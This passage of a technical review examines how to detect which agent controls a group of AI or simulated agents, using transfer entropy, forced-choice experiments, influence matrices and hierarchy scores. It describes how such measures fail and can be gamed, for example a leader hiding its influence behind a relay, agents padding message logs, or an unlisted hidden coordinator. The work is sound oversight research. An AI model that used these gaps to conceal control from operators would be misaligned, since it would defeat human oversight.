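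The usual safeguard is to compare the score with scores from shuffled data. The observer shuffles the sender's actions, which destroys any real connection with the receiver, and recomputes the transfer entropy. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) does this 200 times for each pair of agents. It counts a score as significant if at most 9 of the 200 shuffled scores match or exceed it, which should happen by chance just under 5 per cent of the time.

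By a standard approximation, such a test would need about 13 rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting A's influence on B. Detecting an influence of 0.1 would take almost 1,000 rounds. The approximation is rough for small samples, but a log of ordinary length should be enough to find a strong leader that varies its decisions, provided the agents' behaviour is otherwise steady.

### When behaviour changes during the log

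The shuffling test can give a false positive if the agents' behaviour changes over time. Suppose two agents that have never interacted each choose between options 0 and 1 by coin toss for the first half of a log, then always pick 0 in the second half. If one agent picked 1 in the previous round, the log must still be in its first half, so the other has an even chance of picking 1 next. This gives a transfer entropy of about 0.07 bits, although neither agent affects the other. Shuffling the sender's actions spreads its 1s over the whole log, so a 1 no longer shows that the log is in its first half. The real score is then higher than the shuffled scores, and more data makes the false result more certain.

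Papadopoulos and Psannis tested how much this matters for agents that learn by trial and error. They used a social dilemma, in which agents decide whether to contribute to a common good, and a coordination game, in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents acted at random at first and explored less and less until about round 7,800. The researchers then paired agents from separate runs, so any influence the test reported had to be false. The ordinary test reported influence in all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and in 99.95 per cent of 2,000 pairs from the coordination game.

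Ignoring small scores would not have solved the problem, because the false scores had a median of 0.012 bits, while some real links in the social dilemma scored less than 0.008. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule left the false-positive rate at 100 per cent, as did conditioning on one or two other agents. Keeping exploration constant reduced the rate to 23.5 per cent, which suggests that learning itself also causes drift.

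Three remedies worked better. The first discards the period of change, here the first 8,000 rounds. The second divides the run into 32 blocks of time and shuffles the sender's actions only within each block, so that the shuffled data drift the same way the real data do. The third also shuffles within blocks, but adds the block number to the information used to predict the receiver's action. The table shows how often each remedy found influence between unconnected agents.

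| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block and shuffle within it | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, and their sensitivity tests mostly support this. They took unconnected pairs from the one-learner social dilemma and made the receiver copy the sender's previous action in 4 per cent of rounds. Shuffling within blocks detected 82.5 per cent of these links, compared with 58.0 per cent for conditioning on the block and 48.5 per cent for discarding the early rounds. But when the influence changed slowly over the run, shuffling within blocks detected only 43 per cent of the links, because slow influence looks much like drift.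 Discarding the early rounds detected 57.5 per cent. None of the three methods reduced false positives to 5 per cent in the social dilemma with four learners.

The same problem appeared in tests on random sequences of zeros and ones that involved no agents, so it is not specific to learning. It would also affect language-model agents that plan at the start of a task, write code in the middle and run tests at the end, even if their underlying models never change. An observer of such a group should at least shuffle within phases of the task.

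Another approach compares the same round across many separate runs, so it never mixes early and late behaviour. It falsely detected influence in 1 of 30 pairs in the social dilemma, with 50 runs per estimate, and in 2 of 30 pairs in the coordination game, with 30 runs. But anyone who can run the group that often can probably also intervene in it.

### Using a language model to score messages

Sorting text into categories loses most of its content. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, avoid this with semantic transfer entropy, which uses a language model to predict the receiver's next message word by word. Let $x$ be that message, $n$ its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $C$ the earlier conversation. The score for sender *i* is

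$$STE_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\log_2 p(x \mid C) - \log_2 p(x \mid C \text{ without } i\text{'s recent messages})\Bigr],$$

averaged over the receiver's messages.

The method computes the second probability with the sender's messages still in the text but masked, so that the model cannot attend to them when it predicts the receiver's words. Deleting them would shift everything that follows and change how the model represents the other messages. The mask applies only to the receiver's own message, so if a third agent has replied to the sender or repeated its instruction, the model can still use what that agent wrote. If a leader works through a relay, most of the credit for the workers' messages would therefore go to the relay and little to the leader.

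Three of their experiments tested this measure. In 3,000 artificial conversations, flexible speakers scored 0.52 bits per token as senders, and rigid speakers scored 0.46. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the score was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction. The third experiment used 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist is meant to draw out the client's own reasons for change. The score from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, which fits the idea that poor therapists steer too much. The main findings held with three language models.

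None of these experiments shows that the measure can find a controlling agent. In the first, a single model wrote both sides of each conversation, so there were no separate agents to influence each other. In the second, messages in which the persuader told a personal story scored lower, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean they were less persuasive. The measure concerns the receiver's words, which may differ from its consequential actions. For example, a worker could repeat A's vocabulary in every report and still choose its own supplier.

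Semantic transfer entropy also depends on the message record. It handles record 2 well because the workers' replies don't help predict A's next coin toss. Record 3 has no messages from A to mask. If B announced its choices in advance, as in the earlier example, and the observer treated the text of C's order as C's next message, the measure would wrongly attribute up to 0.32 bits per order to B and none to A. Transfer entropy computed from actions alone gives 0.531 bits from A to C and zero from B.

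### Hidden sources

Even with a complete log of every agent's actions, transfer entropy can be high between agents that don't influence each other if both respond to something outside the log. Suppose a website shows a new random 0 or 1 each round. C copies each digit one round later and D copies it two rounds later, so D's choice always matches C's previous choice. D's own past choices don't help to predict its next one, so the transfer entropy from C to D is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. But forcing C to choose differently would not change D's choice.

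If the agents copy the website less reliably, the error is smaller but still serious. When C and D each follow the website with probability 0.9, D matches C's previous choice 82 per cent of the time, and C scores 0.32 bits. Shuffling does not reveal the error, because C's past does predict D's next choice.

Schreiber designed the measure to exclude the effects of common history and common inputs, but the basic formula conditions only on the receiver's own past. He notes that an observer can also condition on a common source if it is known. In this example, conditioning on what the website showed two rounds before D's choice reduces C's score to zero, but the observer must have recorded the website to do this. Schreiber faced this problem with data from a sleeping patient, in which transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction. He acknowledged that both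 might have been responding to an outside trigger.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* describes transfer entropy as a measure of observed correlation, even though it has a direction. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect influence, and paired replay can settle doubtful cases when someone can rerun the system.

### Leaders whose decisions rarely vary

The opposite error occurs when a leader always gives the same order. Transfer entropy is then exactly 0, as is the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, because a choice that never varies cannot improve any prediction. If A picks option 1 in every round, its influence on each worker is still 0.8.

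No shuffling test can detect such a leader, because shuffling identical actions changes nothing. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes 14 pairs in which one agent always cooperated or always defected. All 14 scored zero, but the researchers did not count them as correct negative results because no other score was possible.

The score also falls well before A becomes perfectly constant.

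| How often A picks 1 | Transfer entropy to each worker | Influence on each worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 bits | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.211 bits | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.025 bits | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0.8 |

A predictable schedule has a similar effect. If A alternates between 0 and 1, an observer with enough of a worker's past can predict the worker's next choice without looking at A. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighbouring units had settled into a repeating cycle of two states. Their mutual information was 1 bit and their transfer entropy was zero. He considered zero correct because the units were exchanging no new information, but it can be wrong as a measure of control, since an agent may follow a routine only because its leader keeps to it.

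Pang and Wang studied how variability affects the score in their model of flocking birds, where they set the strength of influence themselves. The simplest version has two birds. At each step, the follower turns partly towards the influencer's heading, and both headings receive random noise. Pang and Wang defined influence as the average size of the turn the influencer causes, and varied both the noise and the weight the follower gives to the influencer.

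With the noise fixed, transfer entropy rose almost linearly with influence as the weight increased. With a positive weight fixed, influence kept rising as the noise increased, but transfer entropy rose and then fell. More noise in the influencing bird's heading gave the follower more to respond to, which raised transfer entropy, but strong noise in the follower's own heading drowned out its response and lowered transfer entropy.

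The first result is good evidence that transfer entropy can track influence under constant conditions. The second shows that comparing scores can mislead when some agents' behaviour varies more than others'. In the five-agent group, a leader that chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an influence of 0.4 scores 0.119 bits. A leader with twice that influence that picks option 1 in 99 per cent of rounds scores only 0.025 bits, so ranking the two by transfer entropy would put them in the wrong order.

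Pang and Wang also divided transfer entropy by all the information that both birds' present headings give about the follower's next heading. For positive weights, most of the results then fell on a single curve, so the adjusted score was a better guide to influence. But with 400 birds, the relation split into two branches as noise increased and the flock became disordered, so the same level of influence could correspond to two different scores.

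### Senders that matter only together

Transfer entropy can also miss influence when a receiver combines what several agents do. Suppose A and B each choose a recommendation by tossing a coin, and D asks for a human review only if the two recommendations differ. Neither recommendation alone helps to predict D's decision, so the transfer entropy from each agent to D is 0. Both together determine the decision, so the joint transfer entropy from A and B to D is 1 bit.

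James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use an equivalent example to argue that transfer entropy can underestimate influence, and another to argue that it can overestimate information flow. In the second example, a sender tosses a coin each round, and the receiver picks 1 if the sender's last choice differed from its own last choice and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from sender to receiver is 1 bit. But the sender's past alone does not help predict the receiver's next choice, so James and colleagues attribute this bit to the two agents jointly rather than to a flow from the sender.

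Their objection to the word "flow" seems right, but it matters less to someone measuring influence. In this example, changing the sender's choice always reverses the receiver's next choice, so the sender should score high. The case of A, B and D is more worrying, because each sender can reverse D's decision, yet both score zero.

One response is to condition on the other agents as well. Given B's recommendation, A's recommendation determines D's decision, so A's conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit, and so is B's. These scores correctly show that both agents matter, but they can't be shares of a total because they add up to 2 bits and D's decision contains only 1.

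Conditioning can also hide a leader. If A's choices reach the workers through a relay, A's past predicts what the workers will do two rounds later. Someone who already knows the relay's choice learns nothing more from A's, so A's conditional score is 0. James and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it distinguishes direct from indirect effects. An observer who wants to find out who decides needs the unconditional scores too. Likewise, if A and B always give D the same order, each has a conditional score of 0 because the other's order contains the same information.

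Conditioning on every agent also takes far more data. With two options and one past action from each agent, the number of combinations of past actions and one agent's next choice rises from 64 in a group of five to more than two million in a group of twenty.

Another response is to split the information that two sources give about a receiver into four parts: redundant information that either source supplies, information unique to each, and synergistic information that only the two together supply. In symbols,

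$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

The table applies this to three ways in which D might respond, assuming that it does so without error.

| What D does | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A and ignores B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows an order that A and B always give together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts if A and B disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This explains both errors. If D's own past doesn't help predict what D does next, the ordinary score for A is A's unique information plus the redundant part, so the score misses synergy. Conditioning on B removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. *Intrinsic* transfer entropy leaves out the synergy between the sender's past and the receiver's own past. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares intrinsic and ordinary transfer entropy to detect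 that kind of synergy, which is present when the two differ.

Mutual information supplies only three equations for the four parts. Researchers have proposed several definitions to supply a fourth, but they haven't agreed on one, and the definitions can give different answers. Pang and Wang tested three methods on their flock and found none ideal, though they considered two suitable. A full decomposition is also impractical for all but the smallest groups, because the number of parts, according to Goodall and colleagues, grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four.

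Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this kind of decomposition to groups of language-model agents. In the main experiments, ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth around the target, so they did better by adopting different roles.

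Riedl compared three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona, and a third gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the other agents might do. One of the tests asks whether the group's error at time *t*, written $V_t$, predicts its later error better than all the individual guesses $X_{k,t}$ do when their separate contributions are added up:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+\ell}).$$

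A positive result is a sign of synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts redundant guesses several times. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents and the information that trios gave about the group's error. To limit small-sample bias, he sorted the guesses into two categories and added half an observation to every possible combination. He compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data, one that mixed up the agents' identities and another that shifted their actions in time.

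Groups given only the rules showed strong synergy over time but little coordination towards the target. Personas gave the agents stable differences. When the prompt also told them to consider the other agents, these differences complemented one another and served the goal. The results held across several ways of estimating synergy, and Riedl's baselines without coordination did not explain them.

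The agents exchanged no messages, so this is useful evidence that a group can have a structure that no message graph could show. It doesn't show that any agent led, because all the agents responded to the same feedback. Synergy is also a property of a combination of agents, and it doesn't identify which of them directs the others. If synergy is high but every pairwise score is low, an observer has a reason to test agents in combination, for example by changing A's recommendation while holding B's fixed and seeing how D responds.

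## Turning measured influence into a hierarchy

Influence is measured between two agents at a time, but a hierarchy describes the whole group. An observer can combine the measurements in an influence matrix, a table whose entry $I_{ij}$ is the measured influence of agent *i* on agent *j*. For the five-agent group, A's row contains 0.8 for each of the other agents, and every other entry is 0.

When an experimenter forces A's choice and records what the others do, the same runs fill A's whole row of the matrix, so each pair doesn't need a separate experiment. For five agents with two options each, ten sets of runs fill all 20 entries.

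### Noise and net influence

Measured influence is almost never exactly zero, even when the true influence is. With 50 runs for each option, an entry whose true value is 0 has a standard error of about 0.1. If the experimenter sets every entry below 0.3 to zero, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of 20 true zeros will measure high enough to be kept. A's four entries are well above the threshold. A true influence of 0.2 would usually be removed, so a removed entry may be a real influence that is too weak to confirm.

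Finding the leaders takes less data than estimating every link's weight accurately. *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks* (2024) describes a simulated group of 20 agents with two leaders. The researchers estimated the weight of every link from the agents' behaviour, then sorted them into leaders and followers. With a sample size of 100, they identified the network accurately. With 30, the weights were less accurate, but the researchers still sorted the leaders and followers correctly. This was a favourable test, because they knew what kind of model had produced the data.

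An agent's net influence is the influence it gives minus the influence it receives:

$$N_i = \sum_{j \neq i} |I_{ij}| - \sum_{j \neq i} |I_{ji}|.$$

Without the absolute values, an agent that pushes two others one way and two the opposite way could score zero. In the example, A scores 3.2 and each other agent scores −0.8. These scores are the same under all three message records, as are the influences used to compute them.

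*Stability of Leaderless Resource Consumption Networks* (2018) uses the same subtraction to define roles. An agent with positive net influence is a leader, one with negative net influence is a follower, and one with zero is neutral. But an agent that neither influences others nor is influenced by them scores zero, as does an agent that influences four others and is influenced equally by them. Reporting the influence given and received separately would distinguish these cases.

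Adding up a row can also mislead in a large group. An agent with an influence of 0.01 on each of 1,199 others would have a total of about 12, more than an agent that completely controlled ten. Removing entries below a threshold above 0.01 would reduce the first agent's total to zero. This is Dahl's problem of comparing the strength of influence with the number of people affected, and choosing a threshold settles it without justifying the answer.

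### Leaders among agents that learned a task

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used net influence to look for leaders that nobody had appointed. Three simulated agents learned to push a box past obstacles to a target over 20,000 practice attempts. They were rewarded for pushing the box and moving it closer, and penalized for collisions. Each agent's policy, the neural network that chooses its actions, received the other agents' positions and velocities.

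The researchers measured how sensitive each agent's action was to what it observed about the others:

$$\nabla_{ij} = \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial O_j}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(|\nabla_{ji}| - |\nabla_{ij}|\bigr).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent *i* and $O_j$ is the observed state of agent *j*. If $|\nabla_{ji}|$ is large, a slight change in *i*'s position or velocity would greatly change what *j* does. $D_i$ therefore measures agent *i*'s net influence, and the agent with the highest $D_i$ counts as the leader at that moment.

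Agent 1 started directly behind the box, with agent 2 to its right and agent 3 to its left. When the target was at the top left, agent 1 led for steps 0 to 11, as the group pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 led for steps 12 to 37, as the box went between two obstacles and turned left. This makes sense, because turning the box left takes a push from the right. Agent 1 then led again until the end at step 49. When the target was at the top right, agent 3 led during the turn instead. The researchers then retrained the agents from six random starting points in each of three layouts. In some cases the lead changed with the phase of the task, while in others one agent kept it throughout.

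These results are better evidence about who led than about whether there was a hierarchy. The procedure reports a hierarchy whenever one agent's $D$ is higher than another's, and since the three values always add up to zero, it reports one unless all three are exactly zero. The gradient may also reflect collision avoidance, because an agent that swerves to avoid a teammate is highly sensitive to the teammate's position without following its lead. The researchers could have tested this by taking control of the supposed leader and seeing whether the others changed course.

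The method needs no message record (these agents exchanged no messages), but it does need the policies themselves and all their inputs. An outsider who can only send prompts to a language model cannot compute the gradients. An operator with the model's weights could compute them with respect to the numbers that represent a message, but a tiny change in those numbers may not correspond to any message an agent could write. Paired replay avoids both problems because it changes the whole message. Chen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to agents with differing or ulterior objectives, which are the agents an observer most needs to check.

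### Influence through a relay

Suppose the five agents now form a chain of command. A tosses its coin, B copies A exactly one round later, and C, D and E each follow B with probability 0.9 in the round after that, so B is a relay.

The result depends on whether the matrix contains total or direct effects. The total effect of A on C is the change in C's choice when the experimenter changes A's choice and lets every other agent respond. The direct effect is the change in C's choice when the experimenter changes A's choice but holds B's fixed. For A and C, the total effect is 0.8 and the direct effect is 0.

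| Agent | Net influence, total effects | Net influence, direct effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C, D and E (each) | −1.6 | −0.8 |

With total effects, A has an influence of 1 on B and 0.8 on each of the others, and none of them influences A. With direct effects, A influences only B, so B ranks first and an observer would name B, the messenger, as the leader.

Control should be measured by total effects because it concerns whose decision settles what the others do, whether directly or through other agents. If an operator judged agents by their direct effects, A could cut its score from 3.2 to 1.0 by passing its choices through B. This kind of arrangement can also arise when no agent intends to hide its influence. *Emergence of Leadership in Communication* (2017) describes a model in which one leader emerged along with a few sub-leaders. The leader did not directly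 influence the sub-leaders' followers, but it had the greatest possible influence on each sub-leader, and the sub-leaders had far less influence on it.

Total effects still give B a score of 1.4, because the scores can count the same influence more than once. C receives 0.8 from A and 0.8 from B, although both values come from the same order. To recognise B as a relay, the observer has to look at B's column in the matrix, where the entry of 1 from A shows that A determines everything B does.

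Direct effects are useful for other questions. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. A researcher who wants to know what the pill does to the body apart from preventing pregnancy needs the direct effect. An operator who wants to cut A off from the workers likewise needs to know that A's influence runs through B.

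The direct effect may not be a single number, however. Suppose D places an order only if A requests it and B approves, and B approves exactly when A makes a request. The total effect of A's request is 1. If the experimenter makes B approve every time, the effect is still 1, and if the experimenter makes B refuse every time, it is 0. Pearl calls these controlled direct effects. His natural direct effect holds B at what it would have done without the request, which is to refuse, so it is 0. The natural indirect effect switches B from refusing to approving while A makes no request, so it is also 0. The two natural effects add up to 0 although the total effect is 1, because D places the order only when it has both the request and the approval.

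Pearl points out that natural effects are hard to measure in people, because the same person would have to go through the experiment twice. This is easier with software agents, because an experimenter can replay B from the same point with and without the request. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends choosing among these effects based on what one wants to learn.

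The time span matters as much as the type of effect. If the experimenter changes A's choice and looks only one round ahead, B has responded but C, D and E have not. A then scores 1.0 and B scores 1.4, the same wrong ranking that direct effects give. Looking only at the second round misses the influence on B, which by then is copying A's next coin toss. The experimenter can avoid both problems by holding A's choice fixed for both rounds and measuring the others at the end. A much longer span can also mislead. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (Garland, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) notes that in animal groups, too long a lag makes every individual seem to have a similar, random influence on the rest.

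*Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (Kayaalp and Sayed, 2023) models agents that receive evidence about which of several hypotheses is true and repeatedly average their beliefs with their neighbours'. To measure agent *m*'s influence on agent *k*, Kayaalp and Sayed fix *m*'s belief permanently and compute how far *k*'s long-run confidence in the truth falls. The resulting matrix of pairwise influences therefore contains total effects, which include influence that passes through other agents.

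They rank the agents with a method called CausalRank, which gives an agent more credit for influencing agents that are influential themselves. If $C$ is the influence matrix, the scores $q$ solve

$$C q = \rho q,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$. This offers some protection if only direct effects are available. Take the direct effects in the relay example, put 0.5 on the diagonal, as Kayaalp and Sayed do when there are two hypotheses, and add 0.01 to every entry because the method assumes that none is zero. After scaling to add up to 1, A scores about 0.69, B 0.23 and each of the others 0.03. A comes first because B, the only agent it influences directly, is itself influential.

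### When influence is not control

An agent may influence others because it knows something they don't. Suppose A checks suppliers' prices and the others order from whichever supplier A reports as cheaper. A's influence may be 0.8, but the others might be using A only as they would use a price list. The experimenter can test this by making A recommend the more expensive supplier when the others can see the prices themselves. A's influence will fall to nearly zero if they were following the information, and stay at 0.8 if they were following A.

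In Kayaalp and Sayed's model, an agent's influence depends heavily on what the other agents know. Suppose there are five equally central agents and two hypotheses, and the experimenter keeps one agent permanently undecided. If the others receive no evidence of their own, their confidence in the truth ends up at 0.5, so the undecided agent's influence is 0.5. If each of them receives evidence worth an average of 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per round, its influence falls to 0.12, even though every link is as strong as before. The measure counts only the loss of confidence in the truth, so an agent that leads others to the truth has no influence. This keeps good advice separate from control, but it also misses cases where an agent happens to be right and others would obey it even if it were wrong.

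Influence through information can have limits that command would not. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) simulated swarms of 50 agents in which a few had a preferred direction and the rest could not tell which ones they were. The agents with a preference stayed with the swarm, took part of it with them or left alone, depending on how strong their preferences were and how far they diverged.

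Mutual adjustment is another kind of influence without control. Garland and colleagues describe a simulated herd in which each animal follows at most one other, in a chain, but avoids collisions with all the others. They argue that transfer entropy would wrongly report that every animal leads every other. Net influence removes the part of this mutual influence that is equal in both directions, but it can also remove too much. If A influences B, B influences C, and C influences A, all equally, each has a net influence of zero when only direct effects are counted. *Modelling Hierarchical Flocking* (2019) would still class this group as hierarchical, because it calls a group egalitarian only if both members of every pair contribute equally.

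A veto is harder to classify. Suppose V must approve every order and refuses one in a hundred. Forcing V to refuse stops the order every time, so by that test its influence on whether an order goes out is 1. Replacing V with a program that approves everything changes the outcome for only 1 per cent of orders. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures V's ability to stop orders and the second measures how often it does so. V also doesn't affect which supplier the agents propose, unless they have learned what it will refuse and avoid proposing it. In that case V may influence every order without ever refusing one. The experimenter can test for this by telling the agents that V's policy has changed.

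Garland and colleagues define leadership as an unequal *potential* to affect the group. They also describe a narrower kind, in which an individual, such as a sheepdog, deliberately guides the group to a target it would not otherwise reach. The table compares these definitions with two simpler ones.

| What counts as control | Adviser with useful facts | Two agents that copy each other | Rarely used veto | Relay |
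|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any influence | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| Positive net influence in ordinary operation | Yes | No | Barely | If it gives more than it receives |
| Unequal potential to influence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate guidance to a target | Only if it wants a particular outcome | No | Only if it uses refusals to steer | No |

Deliberate guidance is perhaps closest to what people fear from a controlling agent, but identifying it requires knowing what the agent intends, and an agent could also control others dangerously without intending to. For an operator who wants to enforce a limit, unequal potential to influence consequential actions seems the best starting point, because it includes a veto that could matter later. This criterion also counts advisers and relays as controlling agents, so the operator still has to test whether the others follow bad advice and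 whether another agent determines what the supposed leader does.

### Controllers that are not on the list

The influence matrix has rows only for the agents on the experimenter's list. Suppose listed agents A to E each copy Z, an unlisted agent, with probability 0.9. Forcing any listed agent's choice doesn't affect the others' choices, so the matrix contains only zeros and the group seems to have no leader.

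The remaining evidence is shared behaviour that no listed agent accounts for. Any two of the five agents agree in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent if they chose independently. The rate expected by chance has to be calculated from how often each agent picks each option. In the original group, B and C still agree in 82 per cent of rounds when the experimenter fixes A's choice at 1, but two independent agents that each pick option 1 in 90 per cent of rounds would agree just as often. A therefore accounts for all the agreement between B and C, whereas no listed agent accounts for the agreement when the agents follow Z.

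Unexplained agreement can arise without a hidden controller, because the agents may be running on the same model or reading the same website. A hidden controller can also operate without producing any unexplained agreement. If Z always ordered option 1, each agent would pick option 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, and the agents would agree no more often than chance predicts from those rates. The experimenter would have no sign of Z unless he knew what the agents would choose without it.

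Observation alone can suggest the wrong leader. Garland and colleagues give the example of caribou that signal departure by standing up, which a GPS tag doesn't record. If the lowest-ranking animals respond first, they may appear to lead the herd. Transfer entropy produces the same error when two agents copy an unrecorded source and one copies it sooner.

Even a correctly identified leader may be following someone else. *Structural Adaptivity of Directed Networks* (2022) defines leaders as the agents that receive a signal from outside the network, so the direction they give the group begins elsewhere. If a person, rather than a coin flip, chose A's option each round, the influence matrix would look the same. The matrix can show which listed agent ranks highest, but not whether that agent is following someone who isn't listed. Experimenters can reduce this problem by listing shared files,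 websites and outside accounts as if they were agents, then changing their contents and measuring the response.

### Hierarchy scores on the influence matrix

The experimenter can turn the matrix into a graph by drawing an edge wherever one agent measurably influences another, then apply the graph scores to it. In the original five-agent group, the only edges run from A to the others, so the scores are the same as for record 1, whichever message record the observer has. The replies in record 2 no longer affect the scores, and A replaces B at the top in record 3.

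This requires a threshold for deciding which entries become edges. *Mining and modeling complex leadership-followership dynamics of movement data* (2020) uses a similar threshold for moving groups. It computes the share of time each individual spends in a faction led by another and draws an edge if this share reaches a chosen value. Its edges run from follower to leader, so anyone using such a graph has to reverse them before computing reach.

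A low threshold can turn noise into edges. Suppose B's influence on A is zero but is measured as 0.05. If this becomes an edge, it changes all three scores as much as a single reply from B does in the message graph. Weighting edges by the size of their entries would reduce the error in incoherence but leave some of the error in flow hierarchy, because all of A's influence on B would still lie in a cycle. A high threshold removes real influence. For the direct effects in the relay example, a threshold of 0.85 leaves only the edge from A to B, and global reaching centrality falls from 0.81 to 0.25. An observer should therefore report how the scores change over a range of thresholds.

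The scores also depend on whether the matrix includes indirect effects, as in a chain of agents from A to E where each agent after A exactly copies the one before it.

| Effects in the matrix | Edges | Global reaching centrality | Flow hierarchy | Trophic incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.2 |

Global reaching centrality doesn't change because it already follows paths from one agent to the next. Incoherence rises because the edge from A to E should span one level, but the chain between them has four steps. Direct effects are therefore better for counting levels, though total effects are better for finding who decides.

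Reach can still exaggerate indirect influence. If each agent in the chain follows the one before it with probability 0.9 instead of copying it exactly, A's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every step. It is 0.8 on B, 0.64 on C, 0.51 on D and 0.41 on E. With a threshold of 0.5, every direct link is kept and E is fully within A's reach in the graph, but the matrix of total effects has no edge from A to E. An operator enforcing a limit on depth or span would have to decide whether E counts as under A's control.

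## Evidence from systems whose coordinating agent is known

It is easy to judge a measure on the five-agent group because the group is defined as having a particular leader. In real groups of language-model agents, the leader is rarely known in advance, and a measure that works on coin tosses may fail on agents that remember, talk and notice when someone is testing them. It helps to look at systems whose coordinating agent is already known, either because an experimenter appointed it or because investigators could read the agents' private reasoning.

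### Testing a measure in both directions

Two tests can check whether a measure tracks effective control. In a record test, the experimenter changes the message record without changing the agents' behaviour, and the score should stay the same. In a leader test, the experimenter puts another agent in charge but keeps the record fixed, and the measure should then attribute control to that agent.

The three records of the five-agent group already serve as a record test, and the hierarchy scores fail it. A leader test can use record 1, in which A writes to everyone, but have B toss the coin while A, C, D and E copy B. The hierarchy scores do not change, so A stays at the top. Forcing each agent's choice in turn correctly gives A an influence of 0 and B an influence of 0.8 on each of the others.

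Both tests are necessary because a measure can pass one and fail the other. When the leader never varies its choice, transfer entropy fails the leader test because it stays at 0 whichever agent leads, and it passes the record test only for the same reason. Blocking links one at a time passes the leader test if the agents' orders travel along logged links between every pair, but it fails the record test when the leader's links are missing from the log.

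The easiest way to keep behaviour fixed is to edit a copy of the log after the run. This cannot change a score computed only from actions, so this version mainly tests measures that use the log. The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure from the edited log, because a replay from it may give a different result.

Editing a log afterwards does not fully imitate agents that pad their own record, because other agents will read the padding and may respond to it. A more realistic test would have the agents send filler during the run and then check that their behaviour stayed the same. Showing that filler changes A's influence on a worker by less than 0.1 takes about 310 runs for each of A's options, both with filler and without it, or about 1,240 runs in all. This assumes a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that the change is this small, and an 80 per cent chance of success if filler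 changes nothing. Detecting a fall in influence from 0.8 to 0 takes only a handful of runs.

The leader test is harder to set up with language models. A program can keep the message graph fixed by making every agent send one message to every other agent in each round, and private instructions can tell the workers whom to follow. But a model may not obey, and the obvious way to check is to force the supposed leader's decisions, which is one of the methods being tested. Starting with simple programs that copy a named agent with a known probability would avoid this circularity. Language models could replace them once the measures pass the test.

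A limited literature search found no study that applies hierarchy scores, ablation and transfer entropy to the same group while manipulating its message graph, so the two-way test is still a proposal. The closest work is the link-blocking experiments by Li and colleagues. But blocking a link changes both the graph and what an agent can read, so these experiments cannot show how a measure responds to a change in the message record alone.

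### A visible leader, a hidden coordinator and a group of equals

The most relevant experiment on appointed coordinators varied whether the workers knew that they had one. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran groups of five agents 365 times, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had fixed personalities, such as an independent thinker and a silent observer, and the groups had one of three structures:

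- In the visible-leader groups, every agent knew that the first agent was in charge. It summarised the discussion at three scheduled turns and sent out the summaries under its own name.
- In the hidden-coordinator groups, the first agent edited and redistributed messages at the same turns, but its edits reached the workers as system notices that team policy had been updated. The workers' instructions said only that they were equal team members.
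- In the flat groups, all five agents had the same instructions as the workers with a hidden coordinator, and nobody edited anything.

In half of the conditions, a long set of ethical principles also preceded each agent's instructions, with an order to check every response against them. Fukui calls these conditions "heavy" and the others "base". The agents could speak publicly, whisper to particular agents or write a monologue that only the researcher saw.

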